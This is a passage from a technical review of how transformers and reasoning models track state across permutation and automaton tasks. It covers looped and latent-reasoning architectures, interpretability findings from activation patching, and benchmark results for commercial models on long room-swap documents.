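The one-layer construction needs larger vectors for longer lists. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, by Merrill and Sabharwal, describes a looped transformer whose weights and size stay the same for every length. It recognizes any regular language with a block of eight layers that runs ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ times, followed by nine final layers. An input of 1,024 symbols therefore takes 89 layers.

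In each round, most of the eight layers are used to compute whether a position holds a product at the current level of the tree, which depends on the remainder when its index is divided by a power of two. The paper's main lemma is that seven transformer layers can do division with remainder for integers no larger than the position's index. If each round may have its own weights, one layer can compute whether a position holds a product at the current level, and the total falls to 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 5.

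That formula also applies to ordinary transformers, whose depth is fixed. A network with 32 layers can handle up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers up to 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and about 440,000 because it doesn't round the logarithm.) So a fixed-depth transformer can't give exact answers at every length, but in principle it can at the lengths people use. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

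To find out what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on products in A5. The training lists had up to 1,024 elements, and the target at every position was the running product. For each depth, they recorded the longest list on which the best network was at least 95 percent accurate. The results fit the line

layers = 4.8 · log<sub>2</sub> n − 15.8,

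with a correlation (r<sup>2</sup>) of 0.93. By this formula, six layers are enough for about 23 elements and 24 layers for about 310. Each doubling of the list costs about five more layers, whereas it doubles the length of a step-by-step chain. Making the network wider helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width of the vectors added only about seven elements.

The constants in this formula depend on the training setup. At eight layers, it gives about 31 elements, but He and colleagues' eight-layer networks, with vectors of the same width, tracked about 110 at a slightly lower accuracy threshold. Neither group's networks wrote a chain when they answered, but both were trained to predict the running products, so their training data still contained the steps of a chain.

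### Recurrence without written tokens

Many looped networks follow the list from left to right instead of using a tree, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the list's length. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) separates the number of transitions a task requires from the number of times the network applies its layers, since one application updates every position and need not correspond to one transition. In one of the two designs it studies, the number of applications equals the input length n, which removes the written tokens but keeps a serial depth proportional to n. The other chooses the number of applications independently of the input length.

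Looped models also often leave much of their depth unused, according to the summary of earlier work in *PAR* (2026). When researchers added loops to pretrained models, giving each loop a training target led to only modest success on longer inputs, and using the final answer as the target for every loop made it harder for the models to combine steps in new ways. *PAR* instead ties each loop to progress through the input, using intermediate labels or the network's own predictions on shorter prefixes as targets.

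A recurrent network can also pass a vector from each token to the next. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) divides eight layers between an encoder, which reads the input in the usual way, and a decoder, which receives the vector it computed at the previous token. If the decoder has two layers, a list of 64 tokens creates a path of 128 layers in series, although each token passes through only eight. The serial computation is still as long as that of a step-by-step chain, but it doesn't require writing intermediate tokens, each of which would take a full pass through the network.

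This design solved S5 perfectly on lists of 64 swaps when the decoder received feedback at every token. When it processed four tokens at a time, accuracy fell to 19.6 percent on S5 but stayed at 99.0 percent on 64 bits of parity. Both results are averages over several runs, with a spread of about 6.5 points for S5 and 1.7 for parity. Written chains that skipped steps also worked for parity but failed for A5, and the number of cases to learn may explain the difference here too. A block of four bits and the current parity have 32 possible combinations, while a block of four swaps and the current arrangement have 1.2 million if each token is one swap.

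### Continuous latent steps

A model can keep the steps of its chain as vectors instead of converting them into words. The best-known method is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. After reading the question, the model produces a series of "continuous thoughts", using each as an input to the next. A vector can hold more information than a token, so these chains can be shorter than written ones, but they still need one forward pass per thought.

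Continuous thoughts are also harder to train, as Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*. A written chain supplies the right token at every step, so training can process all the steps in parallel. The right values for continuous thoughts are unknown, so the training signal has to travel back from the answer through each thought in turn.

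Evidence that the latent thoughts carry out the steps is mixed. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) altered Coconut's latent vectors and found little effect on the answers. It concludes that the vectors mostly act as placeholders, much like filler, while the model relies on its ordinary computation or on superficial clues in the data. On grade-school maths problems, Amos and colleagues measured accuracies of 32.7 percent for Coconut, 34.0 percent for stepwise internalization, 34.1 percent for a model trained without any chain, and 60.5 percent for one with a written chain. Those problems involve many skills besides state tracking, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of steps.

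*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a method that trains latent steps to match a model that writes out its chain. Its tasks are closer to state tracking: each new input updates a number by a fixed polynomial modulo some integer. For many composite moduli, such as 50, the researchers could find the intermediate values in the latent steps. For prime moduli, accuracy dropped and most signs of step-by-step computation disappeared.

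One possible explanation is that composite moduli make the task easier. Multiplying the state by a number that shares a factor with the modulus erases part of the state. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results. Early inputs then matter less, and the model has fewer updates to follow. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any nonzero number is reversible, as in a group, so it preserves all the information in the state.

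### Thoughts that accompany the input

Amos and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of written and latent steps in a method they call Thinking States. The model reads its input in short chunks. After each chunk, an extra one-layer network writes a thought in ordinary words, and another small network compresses it into a fixed-size vector. The model adds this vector to the next chunk before its early layers process it. For example, if a coin starts as heads and the input is "Alice flips, then Bob flips", the model can write "tails" after the first flip and "heads" after the second. The thoughts never enter the context, so they don't lengthen it.

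The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, on two natural-language tasks, parity and tracking several interacting integer variables. They trained on problems with up to N operations and tested on problems with N to 100. All the models were perfect on lengths within the training range. The table gives their accuracy on the longer tests, in percent.

| Method | Parity, N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 | Variables, N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
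|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 54.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Written chain | 12.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 35.5 | 87.8 |
| Thinking States | 98.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 33.8 | 87.2 | 97.7 |

The written chain scored 12.4 percent on parity, far below the 50 percent that guessing would give. The model probably lost track of the chain's format on long inputs and often gave no valid answer. Thinking States may avoid this because each thought arrives with the next part of the input, so the model doesn't have to search for the next unread update. That search was a major cause of error in Kraus and colleagues' written chains.

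The method shortens the context and reduces the computation per step, since a one-layer network produces the thoughts, but it does not reduce the number of steps. Training used the correct intermediate states, one for each update, and the thoughts follow the same sequence as the chain. When the model answers, it can guess that most chunks need no thought, process them all in parallel, and then go back to the first chunk where the guess was wrong. This takes one more round than the number of chunks that need a thought. A word problem has few such chunks, but in a list of updates nearly every one changes the state, so the number of rounds still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

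### Where each method puts the serial work

In the table, n is the number of updates and L is the number of layers. For looped models, a round is one run through the repeated layers. The evidence column separates proofs, which show whether suitable weights exist, from results in trained networks.

| Method | Passes or rounds | Layers in series | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain, one step per update | about n | about nL | Proved for every finite automaton; trained networks learn S5 and A5 |
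| Every k-th step | about n/k | about nL/k | Trained on parity up to k ≈ 3; failed on A5 at k = 2 |
| Filler tokens | 1 | L | Proved to need more than polynomially many for parity under hard attention; cannot solve S5 if TC0 ≠ NC1; little help in training on parity |
| Log-ICoT, parity of k bits | 1, with k − 1 blank positions | log<sub>2</sub> k | Learning proved for a partly hand-set network; trained only at k = 16 |
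| One looped layer | ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ | ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ | Proved for every finite group; Saunshi and colleagues trained on other tasks |
| Looped block with fixed weights | ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ | 8⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 9 | Proved for every regular language |
| Ordinary deep network | 1 | 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 5 in theory; about 4.8 more for each doubling of n in training | Proved for every regular language; trained on A5 with 6 to 24 layers |
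| Recurrent decoder | n | n times the decoder's depth | Trained on S5 with 64 swaps: 100 percent, or 19.6 percent with four-token blocks |
| Continuous latent steps | 1 per latent step | L per latent step | Mixed results on polynomial updates; Coconut's latent steps had little effect on its answers |
| Thinking States | up to about n | up to about nL | Trained on parity and variables; more accurate than a written chain on longer inputs |

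## Inside a trained transformer: how the next state is computed

A transformer that writes "2, 4, 4, 5" for Ana's rooms may be looking up each room from the last one it wrote and the next swap, as in the proofs. It could also write the same tokens by recomputing every room from the list of swaps, without using its chain. To find out which it does, researchers have examined the activations of trained networks, the numbers that the layers compute.

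### How attention finds the next update

*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on three tasks: copying a string of bits, tracking its parity, and repeatedly replacing a number s with s·x + 1 modulo 11, where x is the next input. The inputs had up to 32 symbols, and the chain of thought had one step per symbol, each a single token.

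In the room example, the four swaps are at positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the rooms the network writes come after it. Once the network has written "2, 4", the newest token is at position 7. The head in the first layer reads the marker and copies its position, 5. The newest token's vector contains that token's position, so the first feedforward network can compute 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the number of the next swap. The head in the second layer then reads position 3 and copies the swap there, which is of rooms 3 and 5.

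The last state is the newest token, so no head has to fetch it. Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so "room 4" is still in the vector when the second feedforward network combines it with the swap to produce the next room. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The transformer in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof divides the work the same way but finds the swap by matching fractions.

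Training did produce iteration heads. On parity, the first head attended almost entirely to the marker, and the second attended to the t-th bit when the network wrote the t-th state, regardless of the bits' values. The network stayed perfectly accurate when the researchers blocked all attention except these two routes, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they blocked either one.

Another experiment tested where the transition table is stored by training a transformer to copy bits, then retraining only its second feedforward network on parity. The model reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The attention layers had learned only to fetch the right bit, which works for any automaton. In other settings, the second head and the output layer also helped compute the transition.

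When the vectors were small, the subtraction was hard to learn, and the first layer of some networks instead copied each input symbol to the next position. Each position then held two symbols, so the second head needed to find only every other position. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity chains, so it must have used a different circuit.

### Exchanging activations between two runs

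Activation patching is the most common way to test whether a network uses a particular activation. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three forward passes. The first two are on similar prompts with different answers, and the third repeats one of those passes but overwrites one activation with its value from the other.

Suppose both prompts contain the chain "2, 4" and differ only in the third swap. In prompt A, rooms 3 and 5 trade places, so Ana stays in room 4. In prompt B, rooms 4 and 5 trade places, so she moves to room 5. We run prompt A again, but replace one component's output at one position with its output from prompt B. If the network now writes 5, the substituted output contains the difference between the two swaps in a form that later layers use. Repeating this for every component and position shows where the information is at each depth.

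### An automaton in the last layers

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) applied this method to transformers that write the running product of a list of group elements in one single-token step per element. They used Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5, the three 60-element groups that He and colleagues later used.

Before looking inside the network, they compared it with eight others of the same depth and width. These were a plain transformer, a looped one, a recurrent one, one with filler tokens, two recurrent networks (a simple RNN and an LSTM) and two state-space models (S4 and Mamba), which, like recurrent networks, pass a vector from token to token. All except the filler model were trained to output the running product at every input position. A list counted as correct only if every product was right.

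With a chain of thought, the transformer was almost perfect on all three groups, even when lists had 100 times as many elements as the network had layers. The RNN and the LSTM also learned A5. The looped, recurrent and filler-token transformers handled longer lists than the plain one but failed as lists grew further. The networks that failed on A5 also failed on long lists from A4 × Z5, although a constant-depth network can solve that task in principle.

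Zhang and colleagues then tested for a counting shortcut like the one Liu and colleagues found for parity. They divided each group into parts, such as the 20 elements of A5 that cycle three items and the 24 that cycle five. Each training list drew its elements from a single part, while the test lists mixed the parts. The transformer with a chain of thought was still perfect, but the LSTM made errors. They note that other shortcuts could pass this test, so they looked at the activations.

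They patched a 12-layer network, GPT-2 small, and scored each component by how much the exchange changed the probabilities of the two answers. If q is the right answer for the prompt, q′ the answer for the other prompt, and P and P* the probabilities before and after the exchange, the score is

½ · [ (P*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P*(q)) / P*(q) ].

The score can be high even when the answer doesn't change, because its first term divides by a probability that is usually tiny. If an exchange raised the probability of q′ from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowered that of q from 0.99 to 0.98, the score would be about 50, but the network would still write q.

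On A5, almost the same components mattered at every step of the chain. The first layer's feedforward network, at the position of the next input element, turns that element into a usable form. The feedforward networks of the last layers, at the newest token, compute the next state. The last layer's network alone contributed 72 percent of the increase in the right answer's score.

### Reading the automaton from the neurons

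Each neuron in a feedforward network computes an activation from the incoming vector and adds a fixed output vector scaled by that activation. Researchers can work out from the output vector which tokens the neuron makes more likely. A5 has 3,600 pairs of a previous state and an input element, and 60 of them lead to each next state. If the network contains the automaton, we should find neurons that are active only on the 60 pairs leading to one state and that make that state's token more likely.

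To look for such neurons, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation on every pair by its effect on the token for the resulting state. They took the 60 pairs with the highest values and assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of them led to that state. A random choice of 60 pairs would include one such pair on average. By this rule, they assigned 90.0 percent of the neurons in the last layer, 79.6 percent in the layer before it and 38.7 percent in the one before that. For 15.5 percent of the last layer's neurons, all 60 pairs led to the same state.

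The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is, because part of the match comes from the multiplication itself. A neuron's effect on the token is the same for all 60 pairs that lead to a given state, so even a neuron that was equally active on all 3,600 pairs would perfectly match the state it promotes most. The match shows which state a neuron promotes, but not that the neuron is active only when that state comes next.

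The second measure avoids this problem by comparing which neurons are active. For two prompts, it divides the number of neurons active on both by the number active on at least one. If one prompt activates neurons a, b, c and d and the other activates a, b, c and e, the overlap is 3/5. An automaton keeps only the current state, so two histories that lead to the same state should activate the same neurons, and histories that lead to different states should activate different ones. At every step, Zhang and colleagues found an overlap close to 1 when the histories led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. They found the same pattern in the other two groups and in GPT-2 large, a larger model.

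The late layers therefore respond to the resulting state, not to the particular list that led to it. The network still has to fetch the next input element, and the researchers found two attention patterns that do this. In one, heads at the newest token read the element directly, as in an iteration head. In the other, which appears on longer lists, information about the whole input collects at the marker between the input and the chain, and heads read it from there.

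They think the heads that directly read the element help the other heads pick the right element out of the mixture at the marker. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, to identify the next element from the newest token's vectors. When they stopped the newest token from reading that element's position, the probe's accuracy fell from above 0.9 to almost zero.

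### Skipped states, wrong states and longer lists

Zhang and colleagues next trained the network on chains in which some intermediate states were missing at random. At the newest token, probes could then find the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in later layers. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the one after it disappeared too. The network was therefore computing up to three transitions in one pass, one after another in successive layers.

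He and colleagues trained networks on chains containing only every second product, and their accuracy stayed at chance. Random gaps may be easier to learn from because many steps still cover a single element, and the network can learn the multiplication table from those steps. The two results are not directly comparable, because the evidence for skipping comes from probes on one network, while He and colleagues measured final-answer accuracy.

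Inserting errors into the chain tests more directly whether the network uses what it has written. When earlier states were wrong but the most recent one was correct, the next token was almost always right. When the most recent state was wrong, accuracy fell to 0.017. We should expect this from a step-by-step automaton, because applying the same group element to two different states always gives different results, so a wrong state leads to a wrong next state.

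Training on chains with such errors raised accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896, but it changed how the network computes the next state. Suppose the chain should begin "2, 4" and someone replaces the 4 with a 1. The network computed the 4 at the position of the token "2", and the vector there still contains it. In its last layer, the retrained network reads that vector and continues from room 4. When the researchers blocked this connection, a probe could no longer find the right next state, but blocking it in a network trained on correct chains made little difference. The retrained network therefore carries its state partly in vectors, and its written chain no longer shows which state it is using.

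Better training data fixed the failures in every condition except longer lists. The researchers trained the network on lists of up to 20 elements and left out position encodings, because networks without them had generalised better in earlier work. The table gives the accuracy on longer lists.

| Elements in the list | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a chain | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
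| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At steps beyond the training length, the active neurons were increasingly those of wrong states. The heads may fetch the wrong element, or the late layers may compute the wrong transition, and the experiment does not separate these causes. The theory of Kraus and colleagues suggests that the heads fetch the wrong element, since they must search over longer distances while the transition is the same at every step. On lists slightly longer than those in training, however, the neurons of the correct states became active again in the last few steps, so their failure to activate cannot be the only cause of the errors.

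### Permutation products in one pass

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 language models, some already trained on ordinary text and some untrained, on lists of 100 permutations from S3 or S5. The models had to predict the running product at every position in a single pass, without writing a chain of thought.

The researchers first worked out what observable signs each of four possible algorithms would produce. A sequential algorithm multiplies one more element in each layer. A parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for S3. An associative algorithm doubles the number of elements covered in each layer, as in the pairing method. The parity-associative algorithm first counts odd permutations to find whether the product is odd or even, then finds the rest of the product by doubling.

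The table shows both routes through Ana's four swaps. As in the product tree, each entry lists where the people from rooms 1 to 5 end up. In the chain, the network computes each row in a separate pass, combining the row above with the next swap. In the single pass, it computes all the rows at once, one column at a time.

| Swap | Chain: state written | Single pass: after one round | Single pass: after two rounds | Parity so far |
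|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 | odd |
| 2 and 4 | 4 1 3 2 5 | 4 1 3 2 5 | 4 1 3 2 5 | even |
| 3 and 5 | 4 1 5 2 3 | 1 4 5 2 3 | 4 1 5 2 3 | odd |
| 4 and 5 | 5 1 4 2 3 | 1 2 4 5 3 | 5 1 4 2 3 | even |

After one round, the third row contains 1 4 5 2 3, the combined effect of the second and third swaps. The rooms never had this arrangement. In the second round, the last row combines 4 1 3 2 5 (the first two swaps) with 1 2 4 5 3 (the last two) to get the final arrangement. For 100 elements, the chain would take 100 passes, while this method would take seven rounds within one pass.

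In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute the parity in the last column by counting. For the fourth row, this rules out the 60 odd arrangements and leaves 60 even ones. The later rounds determine which of those is correct.

Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the algorithms by patching. They ran the network on a list, changed the first element, and ran it again, then restored the original activations at all positions up to some point in one layer. With eight elements and the associative algorithm, information about the first element passes through positions 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the shortest prefix that must be restored to recover the original answer doubles with each layer. With a sequential algorithm, this prefix would grow by one position per layer. Some trained networks showed the doubling pattern throughout.

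In other networks, restoring a prefix in the middle layers recovered the right answer except for its parity, as we would expect if the final position had already counted the odd permutations in the altered list. When the change to the first element preserved parity, these networks showed the plain doubling pattern. The researchers found no network with the pattern of the sequential algorithm, and none with that of the parallel one, even on S3.

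Other measurements were consistent with this division. In the parity-associative networks, probes could find the parity in early layers. After about the second layer, an S3 network gave the right state a probability of one third, the value expected from parity alone, since three of the six states have each parity. Some heads in early layers attended mostly to odd permutations. The researchers scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. On S5, the best head scored 83.6 percent in a parity-associative network and 5.9 percent in an associative one.

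Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on chance, and reordering the training data alone could change it. GPT-2 models learned each algorithm about equally often. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training a network to predict parity beforehand led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

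The two kinds of network differ on longer lists, although both were accurate up to about the training length and then declined steeply. In associative networks, accuracy fell below 98 percent at the same list length for the parity as for the whole state. In parity-associative networks, the parity stayed accurate on lists too long for the network to get the whole state right. Associative networks generally generalised better. When the researchers lengthened the training lists in stages, associative networks that had trained on 25 elements could also handle 50, but parity-associative ones could not.

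*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists associative scans as one of several strategies that transformers learn for tracking state. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a network moves from using a chain of thought to using a single pass. They trained four-layer transformers to write the states of an automaton over 15 to 25 updates, then removed the written states by stepwise internalization.

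Four-layer networks could learn to do without the chain, although doing each of 25 steps in its own layer would need about 25 layers. At a fixed number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones. These results suggest that the network replaces the step-by-step computation with a shallower one when the chain disappears. The new method is less general, since removing more of the chain lowered accuracy on test lists drawn from a different distribution than the training lists.

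### What patching can miss

Patching can show that an activation affects the answer, which a probe cannot do because a network may contain information it never uses. But a component may matter even if patching it changes nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, patching single attention heads had little effect. Yet only attention can move the next element from its own position to the newest token, and blocking that connection removed the element from the newest token's vectors.

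Several heads may share the job, so the others still deliver the right element when one delivers the wrong one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in general. Researchers can run the original prompt and insert an activation from an altered one, or run the altered prompt and restore an activation from the original. The effects measured in these two ways differ by an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. In a simple case with two heads, the output is 1 if the network gets the right answer and 0 otherwise.

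| | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Altered prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Original prompt, one head altered | 1 | 0 |
| Altered prompt, one head restored | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of altering one head | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring one head | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues inserted activations from another prompt. When two heads can replace each other, this method gives a measured effect of 0 for each. Li, Guo and Andreas restored activations, which gives a measured effect of 0 for each of two components that must work together. This problem is less likely to affect their results because they restored whole prefixes rather than single components.

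Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two methods can rank heads very differently. When the original and altered prompts differed by one word, the rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task where the prompts differed more, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. In GPT-2 small, exchanging the activations of all 144 heads had a smaller effect than exchanging only those of the 26 heads known to carry out the task. None of the tasks they tested involved state tracking.

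A second limit is that a circuit researchers find by patching may be one of several that would work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for matching verbs to their subjects from five language models. Each kept at least 80.9 percent of its model's accuracy, and removing them largely eliminated the behaviour, yet circuits from the same model differed in their connections.

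Li, Guo and Andreas also warn that their patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. A network using the associative algorithm would produce the doubling pattern, but so might one that also relied on other features of the input.

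## Reasoning models given permutation problems in words

Researchers trained the small networks described so far on the same kind of problem they were tested on, with chains in a format the researchers chose. General-purpose reasoning models don't get this preparation. Companies train these language models, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering any question. Given a permutation problem in an ordinary prompt, they must identify that it requires tracking a state and choose what to write down. Their chains show how many tokens they use for each update, which may be far more than the problem needs.

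### Sixty orientations of an object

He and colleagues turned the word problem of A5 into a puzzle about a rotating object. Each of the group's 60 elements is named after an orientation, such as Upright-North. The prompt gives the starting orientation, the rotations to apply in order, and one line for each rotation listing where it leads from every orientation. The model has to name the final orientation, which a random guess gets right one time in 60.

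At each step, the model has to find the line for the next rotation and look up the current orientation in it. Each line has 60 entries, so a problem with four rotations includes up to 240 entries, and one with 16 includes about 850, allowing for repeated rotations.

The researchers tested four open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 200 lists at each length from 4 to 16. To test how long the chain had to be, they stopped the model after a fixed number of thinking tokens, between 0 and 2,048, and made it complete a sentence naming the final orientation. To test whether the chain's content mattered, they let the model finish its chain, replaced the chain with the same number of copies of one neutral token, and forced the answer in the same way. The table gives the accuracy with the model's own chain.

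| Model | 4 rotations | 6 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Without a chain of thought, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 0.030 at any length. Chance is 0.017, and sampling noise on 200 lists is about 0.009, so the models were guessing.

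Chains of fewer than 512 tokens did not help either. On the shortest lists, 512 tokens is 128 per rotation, whereas He and colleagues' small trained networks needed only one token per rotation.

The complete chains in the table were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which makes the decline with length hard to interpret. He and colleagues say the decline agrees with their Depth theorem, because a chain of bounded length should help less as the input grows. But the theorem does not predict failure at 16 rotations, because 2,048 tokens can hold the names of 16 orientations many times over. Ordinary errors are a simpler explanation, though a constant error rate would not account for the whole decline. At a constant rate, Qwen3-32B's score of 0.62 at four rotations would mean that it got each rotation right about 89 percent of the time. We would then expect 0.38 at eight rotations and 0.15 at 16,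 but it scored 0.29 and 0.04. Its accuracy per rotation therefore fell with length, perhaps because the table to search grew longer or because the model ran out of tokens.

The control problems show that the failure without a chain has little to do with A5 itself. The researchers used the same prompts with the tables of Z60 and A4 × Z5, which need no chain in theory, but all four models again fell to chance without one. With a chain, they did about as well as on A5. To use a counting shortcut for Z60, a model would first have to detect that 60 arbitrarily named orientations behave like the hours of a clock.

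On another control task, counting marked items in a text, filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by only 0.02 on the shortest texts but by 0.80 on the longest, although counting needs no chain of thought in theory. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on the solvable groups and on counting, and they report that they were wrong.

### Two events in one pass

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave models a stream of events, each an element of S5, and asked for the final state. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3.5-0.8B answered 296 of 299 one-event streams correctly but only 2 of 299 two-event streams. Qwen3.8-27B answered 3 of 100 two-event streams correctly without visible reasoning, typically copying the last event as the new state. When it wrote intermediate steps, it answered 96 of 100 correctly.

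*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found a similar limit in a simpler setting. Four letters start in four boxes, and each update swaps the contents of two boxes. Of 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, 12 could track the boxes reasonably well with a chain of thought. Without one, their average accuracy on lists of four or more swaps was 0.041, about the same as chance (1/24, or 0.042). Accuracy without a chain improved with model size only on lists of two swaps, rising from 0.09 for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 0.58 for the largest.

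Complexity theory does not explain this limit, because the permutations of four items form a solvable group. Network depth does not explain it either, since Qwen3-14B could not track four swaps although it is many times deeper than the four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained to track about 30 elements of A5. Qwen3-14B evidently did not learn to compose permutations inside its layers during general-purpose training.

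With a chain, Qwen3-14B solved 99.7 percent of Xin's problems with 24 swaps, but only 45 percent of He and colleagues' problems with four rotations. Xin's box problems were much easier to carry out because the prompt included three worked examples that set the format, with one line per swap, and each swap only exchanged two letters. A rotation required finding one entry among 60 in the right line of a table. The low scores on A5 therefore measure these lookups, within a limited number of tokens, at least as much as the ability to compose.

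In Lee's longer streams, errors built up even though no run reached its output limit. Qwen3.8-27B solved all the streams of 8, 16 and 32 events. It got every state right in 23 of 25 streams at 64 events, 6 of 8 at 128 events, and only 1 of 4 at 256 events. An error rate of one in 500 events would give success rates of about 88, 77 and 60 percent at these lengths, which is compatible with the results given such small samples. At 1,000 events, the same error rate would give a success rate of 14 percent.

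### A thousand room swaps

In a second test, Lee checked whether current commercial models can reach that length. Each Korean document gives the rooms of five people, followed by 100, 300 or 1,000 lines that each record two people swapping rooms. The model has to give everyone's final room, and Lee counted an answer as correct only if all five rooms were right. Lee ran the tests in November 2026, with five documents of each length.

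The updates name people rather than rooms, so the model needs Ana's and Ben's current rooms to apply "Ana and Ben swapped rooms". The combined effect of the updates is an element of S5, as it is when the updates name rooms.

At 1,000 swaps, three of the ten models solved all five documents by reasoning alone: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 carbon-high solved four, and xAI's Grok 4.7 solved one. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra solved none.

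Lee also reports results on the ten shorter documents for six of these models. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all ten. Sonnet and Nemotron each missed one, and Luna and Qwen3.5-397B solved only three of the five documents with 100 swaps.

One of the 1,000-swap documents happened to end with everybody back where they started. The answer "nobody moved" is therefore right on one document in five, as often as Grok was. On average, this answer puts 1.4 of the five people in the right room, more than Terra (1.2), Luna (0.8) or Qwen3.5-397B (0.6) achieved. (Lee writes that Qwen3.5-397B returned the starting rooms, but it cannot have done so on every document, or it would have scored 1.4 too.)

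Nemotron failed for a different reason. On every long document, it reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens before giving an answer. That limit allows about 33 tokens per swap, which is enough for a model that writes as compactly as Sonnet but far too few for one that uses a couple of hundred.

### Composing outside the model

Lee then ran tests in which the models did not have to compose the swaps. Each model received the document in pieces of 50 lines and only listed which two people swapped in each line. An ordinary program, which Lee calls a register, multiplied the swaps in order, using a table of all products of two elements of S5. Lee tested seven models this way at all three lengths, and all seven solved every document. They included Terra, Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron, which had solved none of the longest documents without the register.

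So the models that failed could read each swap correctly but made mistakes tracking the result. However, the experiment changed two things at once, because a model that reads 50 lines at a time is also less likely to lose its place in the list. The experiment does not show how well the models would have done composing the swaps themselves in short pieces.

The models still wrote about eight tokens for each swap, so their output grew in proportion to the list. But these tokens do not depend on one another, so all the pieces could run at the same time while the program did the serial work. At 1,000 swaps, the median time fell from 136 to 10 seconds for Sonnet and from 314 to 28 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol. The pieces took about 83 seconds in total for Sonnet and 151 for Sol, so without parallel runs Sol would keep most of its saving and Sonnet less than half.

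The register needs every swap to be right. In a separate test, Lee trained a small reading component for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and ran it on streams of 43,687 events. In a repeat on a new machine, the component read 298 of 299 streams perfectly. In the remaining stream it misread event 278, and the state was wrong from that event on, at 43,410 positions. Because permutations are reversible, no later event could overwrite the error.

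Solving five documents out of five is limited evidence, because it is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true success rate as low as 55 percent. Lee, the only author, works for a company, Attractor Dynamics. Lee has not released the trained reading components and the paper grants no patent licence, which suggests a commercial interest in the method that the comparison favours. Lee does report evidence that the method is unnecessary here. A simple text-matching program, combined with the same kind of executor, solved all 15 documents, taking about a quarter of a millisecond at 1,000 swaps.

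### Tokens per swap

Lee gives the median number of reasoning tokens at every length for two models that solved all the 1,000-swap documents. Dividing by the number of swaps gives the tokens used per swap.

| Model | 100 swaps | 300 swaps | 1,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, total | 3,092 | 9,037 | 27,661 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, per swap | 30.9 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, total | 2,389 | 8,169 | 15,534 |
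| GPT-6.1 Sol, per swap | 23.9 | 27.2 | 15.5 |

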